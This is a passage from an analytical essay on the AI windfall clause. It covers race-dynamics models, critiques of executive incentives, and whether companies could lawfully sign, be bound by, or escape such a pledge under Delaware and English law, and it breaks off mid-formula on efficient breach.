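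These results depend on a very large donation. The windfall function that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched takes only about 10% of the profit of a company that earns 2% of gross world product, and always less than half of any company's total profit. In this example, a 10% donation would reduce the chance of disaster by about four percentage points. A clause on those terms could raise a great deal for charity but do little to slow a race.

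Bova and colleagues suggest that companies might agree to pledge even the entire prize, because a windfall seems remote and the promise would make everyone safer. The remoteness of a windfall was a stronger reason in 2021 than it is now.

### When joining pays

Companies could agree to a clause before anyone knows who will lead, which Bova and colleagues call an early clause. Their standard example has two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. The leader has a comfortable advantage in many races, so the average chance of disaster without a clause is only 23%. Each company has an expected payoff of 0.58.

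If both companies pledge the whole prize, neither gains anything by winning, so both choose full safety and each gets 1 − d for certain. Joining is therefore better than having no clause if d is below about 0.42, a threshold Bova and colleagues call the donation enmity limit. An early clause must take the whole prize to guarantee full safety, because the companies might turn out to be almost evenly matched, and then they would be tempted to cut corners on safety to win even a small remaining prize.

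Joining becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous. With five companies instead of two, the formulas give an average chance of disaster of 45% and an expected payoff of 0.33 without a clause. The donation enmity limit rises to 0.67, so the companies would join even if they disliked the causes somewhat more than a rival's victory. The limit also rises when enmity between the companies is higher, or when the maximum capability is lower and the companies are therefore closer in capability.

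Other models only partly support the idea that danger encourages cooperation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two profit-seeking companies that can slow down or speed up at any time, and finds that they cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown when the hazard is low. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, found that even an enormous danger may not restrain a race. If a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, the harm cancels out when each decides whether to deploy first. This is compatible with Bova and colleagues' result, because danger may not lead one company to slow down alone, but it increases what all of them could gain from a binding agreement.

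Companies could also negotiate a late clause, once everyone's capabilities are known. The leader's decision then settles the matter, because any clause that benefits the leader also benefits its rivals. Some clause will both guarantee full safety and leave the leader better off if:

d ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + s)

Here s is the leader's safety without a clause. With the leader 0.2 ahead, s is 0.4 and the limit is 0.71, well above the limit of 0.42 for the early clause. The companies can also choose the smallest pledge that works, which is why 65% was enough in the table. The formula doesn't apply to a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe already, which has no reason to sign.

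Bova and colleagues conclude that companies that join early will rarely want to leave once they learn their positions, but their own standard example does not support this. Suppose both companies pledge everything and have a donation enmity of 0.2. Each can then count on a payoff of 0.8. A company that learns it is more than 0.4 ahead in capability would rather have no clause, because it could keep the whole prize and still be more than 80% safe. Two companies with random capabilities between 0 and 2 are that far apart 64% of the time. The rival would want to keep the clause in all those cases, so the promise has to bind a leader that regrets making it.

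### The assumptions that carry the result

Bova and colleagues borrow the idea of an assurance contract, which takes effect only when all the parties have signed. This protects a company from being the only one to give its money away, but it also means a single company can block the agreement by refusing to sign.

Leading AI companies can make promises together. In September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. It also has no foreign signatories, and a windfall clause that left out serious competitors in China would not meet Bova and colleagues' condition.

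Holdouts can make a large difference in Gan's own model of three companies. In one scenario, an unrestrained race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If all three companies follow a common limit on research, the risk falls to 6%. If only one slows to that pace, its rivals slow down much less and the risk falls only to 57%. These numbers come from assumed inputs, and the restraint is on research instead of profits, but a lone signatory would face similar pressure.

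The prize also has to shrink a lot. Gan divides the industry's future value into a part that goes to the winner and a part that each surviving company would get anyway. When the winner's part falls from half of the total to a quarter, the risk of catastrophe drops from 75% to 48.7%. If the companies placed no value on the donations, a clause would have to take two-thirds of the winner's extra gain to reduce the risk that much. Gan's model differs considerably from that of Bova and colleagues, but in both, the pledge would have to be much larger than 10% or 20%.

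In Tan's model, too, the rival needs a substantial share. Tan studies two competitors who choose when to deploy an advanced AI, and asks how much of the prize the loser must receive before the rush to deploy first stops causing harm. If x is the expected loss that a catastrophe would cause each competitor, and I is the cost of building the system, the required share is:

x ÷ (I + 2x)

The loser needs a third of the prize if x equals I, and about 48% if x is ten times I. Tan proposes a windfall clause to provide this share, but the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues designed pays a distributor, not the losing company. It would have the effect Tan describes only if the losers valued the donations almost as much as their own money.

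Companies may not be racing for money. Tan describes a "saviour premium", the extra reason to win that comes from believing a rival would be more dangerous. Suppose an executive thinks her company's AI has a 90% chance of being safe and her rival's has an 80% chance. By her estimate, letting the rival win adds ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe no matter who gets the profits, so a windfall clause doesn't weaken her reason to race. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

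Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner and the losers have the same donation enmity, meaning that they like or dislike the causes receiving donations to the same degree.

### Could the clause make the race worse?

That assumption fails if the winner chooses the causes. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (Larks, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the clause would mainly benefit the chief executives of successful companies. Normally, an executive can spend only a small part of a company's profits as they wish. The board oversees large decisions, and the rest belongs to a broad group of shareholders, including pension savers and index fund owners. If the clause lets managers direct the donations, it transfers money from those shareholders to causes the managers favour.

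Although the executive could not spend this money personally, very rich people often care more about politics and philanthropy than about more luxuries, and Larks thinks they would value a vast charitable account roughly as much as personal wealth. Ben West, another participant in the discussion, gave an example that Larks endorsed. An executive who owns 10% of a company can normally expect 10% of its profits. If the clause takes half of all profits, the executive gets 5% personally and directs another 50% to charity. Many executives might prefer that, which would give them more reason to win.

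The clause would also make losing worse. Rival executives probably own shares in the winning company through their retirement accounts and other investments, and the clause would make those shares worth less. They would also see a competitor spend a fortune on causes they might oppose. Larks concludes that the clause would probably encourage a destructive race.

West's figures overstate the effect for the windfall function that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched. If a company earned 2% of GWP, an executive with a 10% stake would get about 9% of the profit personally and direct another 10%. That 10% would still be $264 billion a year in the 2026 economy.

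Bova and colleagues' model can accommodate this objection if the winner and the loser have different levels of donation enmity. Suppose the winner donates half the prize in the earlier example of two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2.

| How the companies regard the donations | Winner's d | Loser's d | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | – | – | 60% |
| Both are fairly content with the causes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 28% |
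| The winner chooses, and the loser dislikes the causes as much as losing | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| The winner chooses, and the loser strongly opposes the causes | 0 | 0.8 | 69% |

When the winner values the donations as much as its own profits, the clause makes the race safer only if the loser would rather the winner donated the money than kept it. If the loser is indifferent, the clause doesn't affect safety. If the loser would rather the winner kept the money, the clause makes the race more dangerous, as Larks predicts.

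### The replies

When a reader of Larks's post asked whether board oversight would solve the problem, Larks doubted it. Many technology companies have weak boards, because either the founders hold shares with extra votes or the directors are their friends. Such a board might stop an executive from spending the money on yachts, but it would probably leave the executive free to choose among charities.

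Another commenter suggested letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would reduce the executive's incentive to race, but said it would also make the clause less distinctive. A shareholder who already gives to charity could give less elsewhere and end up in almost the same position as without a clause.

Commenters also questioned whether ownership of these companies is so widely spread, pointing out that index funds vote on behalf of many small investors and that rich people own far more shares than anyone else. Larks replied that more than half of Americans have some exposure to the stock market, so even this unequal distribution is less concentrated than control by one executive. The argument about racing is stronger if rival executives own a lot of shares, since they then have more to gain from a competitor's success.

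The most important reply was that the plans O'Keefe and colleagues sketched would give the money to a trust outside the company's control, not to the chief executive. Larks conceded that the criticism was aimed at how companies would probably carry out the idea. Larks knew of no company that had made such a promise and set up a legally binding trust, and expected managers to have a great deal of influence over any trust they created.

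As a remedy, Larks proposed naming the beneficiaries in advance and, ideally, having every company choose the same ones. The suggestions included the United Nations, the American government and equal cash payments to everyone in the world, though Larks thought none of them ideal. Payments to investors in all the competing companies might be the most direct way to reduce the incentive to race, but would probably violate antitrust law.

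This remedy would bring the clause close to the one Bova and colleagues analysed. Their result applies when a contract names the recipients before the race is decided and keeps the money away from the winner's managers, while Larks's argument applies when managers can choose the recipients or the people who run the trust. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to win their cooperation, which could give managers some of this control. The more an executive values that influence, the more reason rivals have to fear losing the race.

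Even with a well-drafted contract, it would remain unclear how much rival executives dislike the recipients. Bova and colleagues chose values for this dislike, or "donation enmity", instead of measuring it. Researchers could ask executives at competing companies whether they would rather see specific recipients get the money or a rival keep it. The executives would probably prefer equal payments to everyone over payments to a foundation that one company had named after itself.

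## May a company make this promise, and does the promise bind it?

Directors who sign a windfall clause commit the company to giving away money that would otherwise belong to its shareholders. Delaware law requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to try to maximize its long-term value for its shareholders. They may consider employees, customers and the public only as a means to that end, as Greco and Guarnera explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

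A Delaware statute allows corporations to give to charity and sets no limit on the amount, but the courts require each gift to be reasonable and use the tax code's 10% deduction limit as a "helpful guide". Under the function that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched, a company with a large windfall would exceed that limit every year, and a shareholder could argue that its gifts were unreasonably large.

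### Why a board may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court would judge the decision to sign rather than the payments made many years later. They start from the business judgment rule, under which a court presumes that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who cannot rebut this presumption will usually lose unless the decision wasted the company's assets. Without the rule, directors would avoid risky investments that are good for shareholders on average, and judges who already knew the outcome would be too quick to find fault. The benefit of a decision can be intangible or uncertain, so directors can justify a gift by the goodwill it earns. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court struck down a corporate gift.

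The closest Delaware precedent is *Sullivan v. Hammer*. In 1989, directors of Occidental Petroleum approved a museum in Los Angeles that would house the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer, and carry his name. Occidental would spend about $50 million on construction, including a garage for its own use, and $35.6 million on an annuity to fund the museum's early years, together about 15% of its 1988 pre-tax earnings. Shareholders sued, and the parties disagreed about whether the whole gift was worth 7% of Occidental's net income or more than 15%. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, found the gift "within the range of reasonableness" without settling the point. Delaware's highest court affirmed the result in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991).

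The case is weaker support than it looks, because both courts were reviewing a settlement. The Court of Chancery decided only that the shareholders would probably have lost at trial, and it called what they got from the settlement "meager". Holland asked only whether that court had abused its discretion. Occidental also got a museum next door to its headquarters that it could use to promote its business, and most of its spending was one-time, whereas a windfall clause could take a similar share of profits every year. The case suggests that 10% is not a strict ceiling, but it gives little indication of how far a company may exceed it.

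Larks worries that executives would use a windfall clause to fund their own favourite causes. Fiduciary duty is unlikely to prevent this if a company may build a museum for its chief executive's paintings. O'Keefe and colleagues found that Delaware courts seem untroubled by gifts to managers' "pet charities", although a manager employed by the charity would probably lose the protection of the business judgment rule.

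O'Keefe and colleagues measure the clause by its expected cost on the day the company signs, which is tiny if a windfall is unlikely and distant. They cite a case about Tyson Foods, which had promised benefits to a consultant's wife after his death. The judge wrote that the relevant figure would be the cost of the risk when the company made the contract, not what it eventually paid.

They then compare the clause with stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005, Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy shares at 6 cents each. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. Zuckerberg used the options to buy 120 million shares in 2012 and 2013, paying $7.2 million for stock worth about $5.35 billion. People judge the grant by the options' small value in 2005, not by the later gain of $5.3 billion,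 which would be absurd pay for running a $100 million company.

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about how the clause would fare in English law, credits Peter Wills with observing that options give an executive a reason to raise the company's value, which benefits the shareholders who pay for them. A promise to a charity has no such effect. The comparison with options therefore shows that a contract can be lawful even if it becomes extremely expensive, but directors still have to explain what the company gets in return for the clause.

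### Could a board still use this argument in 2026?

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that signing might breach directors' duties if windfall profits were "imminent", but they don't say how soon that means. A company with a 10% chance of a $5 trillion windfall by 2035 would face an expected cost of about $20.7 billion a year. That is about 15% of NVIDIA's pre-tax profit in its last full fiscal year, close to the share of profit that critics said the museum cost Occidental. For a developer that is still losing money, any gift exceeds 10% of taxable income.

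A court could instead compare the expected cost with the expected windfall. The probability of a windfall multiplies both, so it cancels out. In the $5 trillion example, the clause's share is just under 10%, which is within the traditional guide. *Sullivan v. Hammer* doesn't settle which comparison is right, because the museum's main costs were neither remote nor uncertain.

If a windfall is more likely, the promise's benefit to the company is harder to defend, because a board signing in 2026 would probably have to argue that protection from special taxes or nationalization was worth billions. The business judgment rule would still help, since a judge would not recalculate the odds, but the directors would need to show that they had informed themselves. Occidental's directors had a 96-page memorandum from a law firm, a tax opinion and advice from the company's accountants. An AI company's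 board would want comparable advice on the chance of a windfall and on what the promise might prevent. Its estimates would also have to match what the company tells investors, because a company that raises money by describing vast future profits can't easily tell a judge that those profits are unlikely.

The directors' motives matter too. In a case about Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court approved a definition of bad faith that includes intentionally acting for a purpose other than the company's best interests. If directors of an ordinary corporation said they had signed a windfall clause purely for humanity's sake, at their shareholders' expense, those shareholders could use the statement as evidence of bad faith.

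### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, can openly give charity as its reason for the promise. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision about that balance meets the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

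Delaware judges first ruled on these duties in July 2026, when the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. MPower Financing, a student-loan company short of cash, had accepted money from two existing lenders on terms that could raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available for the shareholders. The court dismissed the case, holding that this duty did not apply to MPower's directors because they also had to weigh other interests. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026), the court read the phrase about "sound judgment" as ruling out only corporate waste.

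This makes a windfall clause much easier to defend. The board could treat helping displaced workers as a reason in itself, so it would not have to pretend that a windfall was unlikely or that the promise would pay for itself. But *Drakes Landing* concerned a financing, and the shareholders had conceded that the directors who approved it were independent. The court did not have to decide whether the reasonableness test for gifts applies in the same way to a public benefit corporation. A clause that gave away nearly everything might still count as waste.

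The statute also limits who can sue directors for striking the wrong balance. Shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million in shares. In a private company worth $500 billion, they would need $10 billion in shares. People who hope to benefit from the company's public purpose have no claim against its directors under these provisions. The Delaware Code therefore gives a board more freedom to sign a windfall clause, but it doesn't require a company without one to share its profits.

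### What makes the promise binding

American courts generally don't enforce a promise to give money unless the other side gives or promises something in return, known as consideration. The distributor could provide this by promising to set up charitable programmes and publicize the company's part in them. The two sides don't have to exchange equal value, so the distributor's promise could be enough to make a company's promise of billions enforceable.

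If the distributor promises nothing in return, it could invoke promissory estoppel. Under this doctrine, a promise binds a company if the company should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, treats pledges to charity as binding even without proof that anyone relied on them. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five yearly instalments and dies after paying two. The donor's estate owes the rest because the university continued its fundraising campaign.

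California and New York are stricter and require some response to the pledge. In 1890, New York's highest court refused to enforce a pledge to a Baptist church because the donor had died before the church did anything in reliance on it. In 1927, the court enforced a pledge to Allegheny College, finding that the college had implicitly promised to maintain a memorial fund in return. O'Keefe and colleagues think a windfall clause would meet this standard if the pledge led someone to set up a distributor or persuaded other companies to sign.

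Promissory estoppel has a serious weakness, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention only in an endnote: a court may limit the award to what the charity lost by relying on the promise. A distributor that had spent $20 million on offices and staff might then recover only that amount from a company that owed it $264 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this unlikely, because courts often enforce such promises in full. But in one of their examples, a California court enforced a promise of $2,000 when the other side had spent just over $1,500 relying on it. A judge might be less willing to enforce the full promise if it was worth thousands of times what the distributor had spent. The company and the distributor should therefore exchange real obligations from the start and use promissory estoppel only as a fallback.

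### Could a shareholder stop the payments?

If a company signs a windfall clause properly and earns a windfall years later, a shareholder who asks a court to stop the first large payment would probably be too late. Delaware courts generally allow three years for a claim that directors breached their fiduciary duties, starting when the directors act. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a dispute over a 1986 contract in which Seaboard chartered seven ships for ten years. Shareholders sued in 1990, arguing that each payment was a new wrong, but the judge held that any wrong had occurred when Seaboard made the contract.

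A shareholder who objects to a clause signed in 2026 would have until 2029 to sue, which may be long before anyone knows whether the clause will cost anything. The deadline protects the clause well if the windfall is decades away, but less well if it is close. If NVIDIA kept growing at its late-2026 rate, it would earn a windfall within those three years, and a shareholder could sue in time with evidence of an actual cost.

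Even then, the shareholder would have to show that the payment itself was improper. In the Disney case, shareholders challenged the severance paid to Michael Ovitz, the company's departing president. They argued that the payment was wrong even if the directors had validly approved the employment agreement that required it. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this, partly because the committee that approved the agreement did not have to approve the payment again. By the same logic, a company that pays what it owes under a valid windfall clause is not making a new gift.

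An injunction, a court order to stop the payment, would also require proof of irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair. Losing a known sum of money normally doesn't qualify. A threatened breach of fiduciary duty may qualify automatically, but O'Keefe and colleagues found this principle in only one Delaware case, from 1964.

Finally, the judge would weigh the harm to everyone affected, including the distributor. In 2012, shareholders of the pipeline company El Paso challenged its sale to Kinder Morgan. The judge thought the shareholders would probably win on the law and would suffer irreparable harm, but refused an injunction that would have held Kinder Morgan to terms it had never accepted. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that a Delaware court would not block payments to a distributor with a valid contract.

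They are probably right, though they sound more certain than their cases justify. Kinder Morgan was a commercial buyer with obligations of its own, and a court might be less sympathetic to a charity that had given almost nothing in return. In the 1986 Revlon takeover case, Delaware courts blocked a friendly bidder's contract rights after finding that the bidder and Revlon had used them to shut out a rival. A distributor run by the signatory's own executives might also struggle to show that it was an innocent third party, so an independent distributor would help in court as well as reassure rivals.

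### England and China

English law matters because Google DeepMind is based in England and companies elsewhere often choose English law for international contracts. Directors would find it easier to defend signing a windfall clause under English law than under Delaware law. English directors must act in the way they honestly believe will promote the company's success, and a court will generally intervene only if they acted in bad faith or made a decision no reasonable director could have made. *England & Wales & Windfalls* found no fixed limit on the size of corporate gifts, though it calls this its least researched point.

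Almost anything can serve as consideration in England, and in one case three used chocolate wrappers were enough. But promissory estoppel works only as a defence there, so a distributor could not sue on it. The company could instead make its promise in a deed, a formal document that binds without consideration. A court would not order specific performance of a deed for which the distributor had given nothing, so the post recommends combining a deed with consideration. If the clause pays in shares, shareholders must normally approve the new shares, and waiving existing owners' right to buy them first requires 75% of the votes. DeepMind could easily get both approvals, because Alphabet owns all of it.

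The clause could also be void under competition law. The safety benefits that Bova and colleagues found depend on an agreement among all the leading companies. Britain's competition authority could treat such an agreement, or even a public campaign to get rivals to sign, as collusion that reduces the companies' spending on research. The post considers this unlikely but advises companies not to publicize their signatures. Companies that followed this advice would lose much of the goodwill that is supposed to justify signing, and the distributor would have to offer something other than publicity as consideration. The post's main concern, however, is what an English court would order if a company broke its promise.

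Chinese company law, as O'Keefe and colleagues described it in 2020, tells companies to "bear social responsibilities". Courts do not enforce this provision, which is a statement of aims, although its wording sounds more favourable to such a promise than Delaware's focus on shareholders. China also allowed companies to deduct gifts of up to 12% of their profits and carry any excess into later years. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that none of them is an expert on Chinese law. Cayman Islands law may matter more for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which are among the largest Chinese AI companies, because their parent companies are incorporated there. The Cayman rules for directors appear broadly similar to Delaware's, and possibly easier to satisfy.

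## Could a company escape the promise once the money is real?

A board may be able to sign a windfall clause lawfully, and the clause may bind the company from that day. But once the company owes a fortune, it has a strong reason to look for a way out and plenty of money to spend on finding one. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that trillions of dollars could be at stake, and they considered three ways a company might escape: shifting profits to a related company, paying shareholders first, and selling the technology to a company that has not signed.

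### Shifting profits and paying dividends

A signatory could arrange for a subsidiary, parent or sister company to earn the windfall. Suppose the signatory splits its business among three subsidiaries, each with a profit of 0.9% of GWP. If the sketched windfall function applied to each subsidiary separately, the three would owe about $30 billion in total in the 2026 economy. If it applied to their combined profit of 2.7% of GWP, they would owe $441 billion.

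O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of the whole group, wherever it earns them. Consolidated accounts already include the profits of majority-owned subsidiaries. American law also lets creditors undo a transfer that a debtor made to put property out of their reach, and a transfer to a related company can be evidence of that intent.

This is a good answer if the company at the top of the group signs. A subsidiary that signs alone would have to make promises for a parent and sister companies it doesn't control. Those promises are harder to enforce, so a signature from Google DeepMind would be worth much less than one from its parent, Alphabet. The contract also needs to cover companies the signatory owns less than half of. Otherwise, the signatory could keep 49% of its most profitable business and give the rest directly to its own shareholders.

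Paying dividends first could leave the company with too little cash to pay what it owes under the clause, although it would not reduce the amount owed, because dividends don't reduce profit. Delaware generally allows dividends only from a company's surplus, which is roughly what remains after subtracting its debts and a fixed amount of capital from its assets. A binding obligation under the clause would count as a debt. A narrow exception allows a company without a surplus to pay "nimble dividends" from its profits in the current or previous year. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the contract require the company to pay the distributor before it uses this exception. English companies can pay dividends only out of profits, and *England & Wales & Windfalls* lists this route among the problems that need no fix. These safeguards help only if the promise is legally binding when payment falls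 due.

### Selling the technology

O'Keefe and colleagues answer the last objection with an imaginary company, XYZ Corp., whose AI is worth $X trillion in today's money. Its shareholders can expect a third of that value and the distributor two-thirds. If X is 3, keeping the technology would earn the shareholders $1 trillion. If XYZ sold it, the price would count as profit and the clause would take two-thirds, so the shareholders would lose from any sale below $3 trillion. Directors who accepted less would breach their fiduciary duty. At $3 trillion or more, the distributor would get at least as much as without a sale.

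| What XYZ does | Distributor | XYZ's shareholders | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the technology | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | – |
| Sells for $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0 |
| Sells for $2.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| Sells for $2 trillion, and the price doesn't count as profit | $0 | $2 trillion | $1 trillion |

The last row, which is not part of the original example, shows what happens if the clause does not cover the sale price. The shareholders would gain from any sale above $1 trillion, and a buyer would pay up to $3 trillion, so the directors' duty to their shareholders would favour the sale.

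The price must also reflect what the technology is worth. Suppose a signatory's controlling shareholder believes that one business unit has an 80% chance of soon earning a windfall, but outsiders see only a promising research group. The signatory sells the unit to an unsigned company for shares in that company, then distributes those shares to its own shareholders as a dividend. If the two companies value the unit at $100 billion, the sale falls below $126 billion, where payments start under the sketched function. A signatory with no other profit would owe nothing, and its shareholders would collect any windfall through their shares in the buyer.

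The answer from O'Keefe and his coauthors therefore works best for a sale made after everyone knows what the technology can earn. The sketched function then discourages a sale even more than the XYZ example suggests. A business that earned 2% of GWP every year would be worth about $25 trillion at a 10% discount rate. A company that sold it for that price would report many years of profit at once and owe 34% of the price. If it kept the business, it would owe only about 10% of each year's profit.

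The function's low rates also make an early sale for shares less tempting. Shareholders who can keep 90% of a windfall by not selling would gain from the sale only if they ended up with more than 90% of the buyer. If the companies valued the unit at $100 billion, the rest of the buyer could be worth no more than about $11 billion. A sale to such a small company would look suspicious, and English courts can order a sham company to honour a contract if its owners set it up to evade that contract.

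O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim to have found every route, and there are at least two others. One is to welcome a ruling that the clause violates competition law, which would void it. Britain's competition authority could also fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, but *England & Wales & Windfalls* points out that a successful company might consider this a good bargain. A company with $5 trillion in profit and a 20% margin would face a fine of at most $2.5 trillion, while paying $488 billion a year forever would have a present value of $4.9 trillion. Its directors might still resist such a ruling, because they could face disqualification or criminal penalties.

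The company and the distributor could also agree to change the contract, much as OpenAI removed its profit cap in a restructuring. A distributor whose leaders owe their positions to the company might not resist much.

### A ratio of one to a million

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher who later led alignment work at OpenAI and Anthropic, doubted that anyone could close all the loopholes in advance. He wrote a critique in 2020, which O'Keefe published under the username Cullen as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022).

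Suppose a company that signed a clause earns $11 trillion in a year. Leike argued that the company could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. Lawyers have to draft the clause long before that, when the windfall may still never happen, so their budget will be tiny by comparison. Even if they had $10 million, which Leike considered an "insanely high budget", the company could spend a million times as much trying to escape the clause.

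Leike admitted that these numbers were made up, but looked for real legal battles that were as unequal. In the Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement, cigarette companies agreed to pay American states $206 billion over 25 years. The states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion. To be outspent a million to one, the companies would have had to spend less than $8,000, which might not have paid for someone to attend most of the hearings.

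The "McLibel" case came closer. In 1990, McDonald's sued two people who had handed out flyers accusing it of destroying rainforests and mistreating animals, among other things. One was a part-time bar worker earning at most £65 a week, and the other was an unemployed postal worker. They could not get legal aid, so they represented themselves and spent about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars. Some of their witnesses never testified because the defendants could not afford the plane tickets. The defendants lost and had to pay £40,000, although the judge upheld some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that the trial had been unfair. McDonald's had outspent them by less than a thousand to one. Leike concluded that there is no evidence the legal system would withstand a contest a thousand times more unequal.

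The $10 trillion figure fits Bostrom's original sketch, in which a company gives up everything above $1 trillion. Under the function that O'Keefe and his coauthors sketched, a company with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion in the 2026 economy, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to escape the promise. The ratio would fall to about one to 200,000, still far more lopsided than in the McLibel case.

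A more serious problem is that the comparison mixes two kinds of spending. The $10 million pays for drafting, years before any dispute, while the tobacco and McLibel figures are what each side spent on the dispute itself. A distributor would not be limited to what remained of the drafting budget. Leike added a caveat from Richard Ngo that the beneficiaries would also have reason to spend trillions if they could raise the money. They might do this by giving their lawyers a share of the winnings, which is why the states' fees in the tobacco case were so high. A distributor with a claim to $488 billion could offer its lawyers 1% of whatever they recovered, or up to $4.9 billion.

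In the comments on Leike's critique, Brad West argued that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once each side has hired excellent lawyers and examined all the evidence, the result depends more on the judge and the facts than on another trillion dollars. This is convincing for a trial about an overdue payment but less so for the search for loopholes, because the company needs to find only one and can also spend its money on lobbying, new corporate structures or a move to another country.

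Paolo Bova, who had studied how the clause would affect an AI race, asked who would oppose a company that tried to escape its promise. AI that could produce a windfall would probably make governments and other organizations richer too, and some might pay to defend the clause. But Bova was unsure that they would make this a priority.

O'Keefe agreed and was "not very sold" on Leike's critique. In the worst case, a huge number of people would each have a small claim and would struggle to organize, although a class action might help. It would be better to have one or a few recipients with enough at stake to justify the cost of suing. O'Keefe also wanted the company to pay the legal fees of anyone trying to enforce the clause, and to accept conditions that lenders commonly impose, such as rules about its accounts and where it is legally based. He thought the best option would be to turn the right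 to payment into a financial security, similar to a bond.

These replies largely answer the claim that the distributor would be hopelessly outspent, as long as it is independent and has money before the dispute begins. Some of that money could come from the small payments due before a windfall. NVIDIA would have owed $233 million for its last full fiscal year, 23 times Leike's drafting budget, and a distributor could set aside part of such a payment for lawyers.

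### What a court could order

The main concern in *England & Wales & Windfalls* is that even a rich distributor depends on what a court is willing to do for it. The paper's author, a law student, described the series it belongs to, *Towards a Worldwide, Wateright Windfall Clause*, as "shallow investigations", so its conclusions need checking by an experienced barrister. But the legal principles behind the concern are well established.

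The distributor is in the strongest position if the company has already earned a windfall and refuses to pay, because the company's accounts show how much it owes. Its position is much weaker if the company breaks the contract before any windfall, for instance by selling its technology in bad faith, because the distributor has then lost only a chance of receiving money.

Damages under English contract law are meant to put the injured side where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. They cover losses that both sides knew, when they signed, might follow from a breach. If the loss is hypothetical, the judge estimates how likely it was, but ignores any chance that is "remote speculation". A distributor that lost a 10% chance of a single $488 billion payment could recover about $49 billion if the judge counted that chance, and nothing if the judge considered it too speculative.

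A judge might well have dismissed such a claim a few years ago. In late 2026, with NVIDIA's profits running at about 0.25% of GWP a year, it is easier to argue that an AI company could reach 1%. But the distributor would have to prove that a particular system had a real chance of producing a windfall, using technical records that the company controls. Executives who planned to evade the clause could also keep their discussions private and leave no record of them.

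The distributor could ask instead for specific performance, an order that the company do what it promised in the contract. English judges can choose whether to grant it, and usually do so only when money can't make up for the loss, as with land or a unique object. Since the clause is a promise to pay money, a judge might decide that damages are enough, even if most of the loss is too speculative to be included in them.

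A judge would also refuse to make the company break a contract with a buyer who had acted in good faith, so an early sale could remove the very remedy that the distributor needed. An injunction could stop a sale, but only if the distributor heard about it in time, and a company can transfer the rights to software in an instant. To reverse the sale for shares described above, the distributor would have to prove:

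- what the business unit was worth at the time;
- that this was enough to trigger the clause;
- that the signatory broke the contract deliberately or negligently;
- that the buyer acted in bad faith.

English insolvency law lets courts reverse some transfers meant to keep assets from creditors, but the distributor would need to show that the company had received significantly less than the technology was worth. The technology's value would depend on how likely a windfall was at the time of the transfer.

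Delaware courts protect innocent buyers too. In *Arnold v. Society for Savings Bancorp*, a company's directors had made misleading statements to shareholders about its merger with a bank. The Court of Chancery still refused to undo the merger, because the bank had relied on it and no one had shown that the bank did anything wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the case as evidence that a court would protect an innocent distributor from a shareholder's legal challenge. The same reasoning would protect an innocent company that bought the technology from the distributor.

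American law does have the advantage of requiring both sides to perform every contract in good faith, which could help a judge deal with tricks that the drafters never imagined. English courts rarely read such a duty into a contract, and they have often interpreted written good-faith clauses narrowly. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends that the contract begin by explaining its purpose and then combine a general duty of good faith with specific prohibitions. For example, the company might have to give a day's notice before exchanging any rights in its AI for shares, so that the distributor could seek an injunction. The paper also advises English companies to look for a more suitable governing law, and foreign companies not to choose English law.

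### When breaking the promise is cheaper

Weak remedies can make breaking the contract profitable even if the company has no legal excuse. Lawyers and economists call this efficient breach. Suppose a company owes $488 billion and believes that the distributor has a 50% chance of enforcing the full payment. If the company refuses to pay, its expected payment is $244 billion, so even with $1 billion in legal fees, it would save $243 billion on average.

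If C is the amount owed, q is the chance of enforcement and L is everything else that a breach costs the company, including legal fees and damage to its reputation, then refusing to pay is cheaper when:

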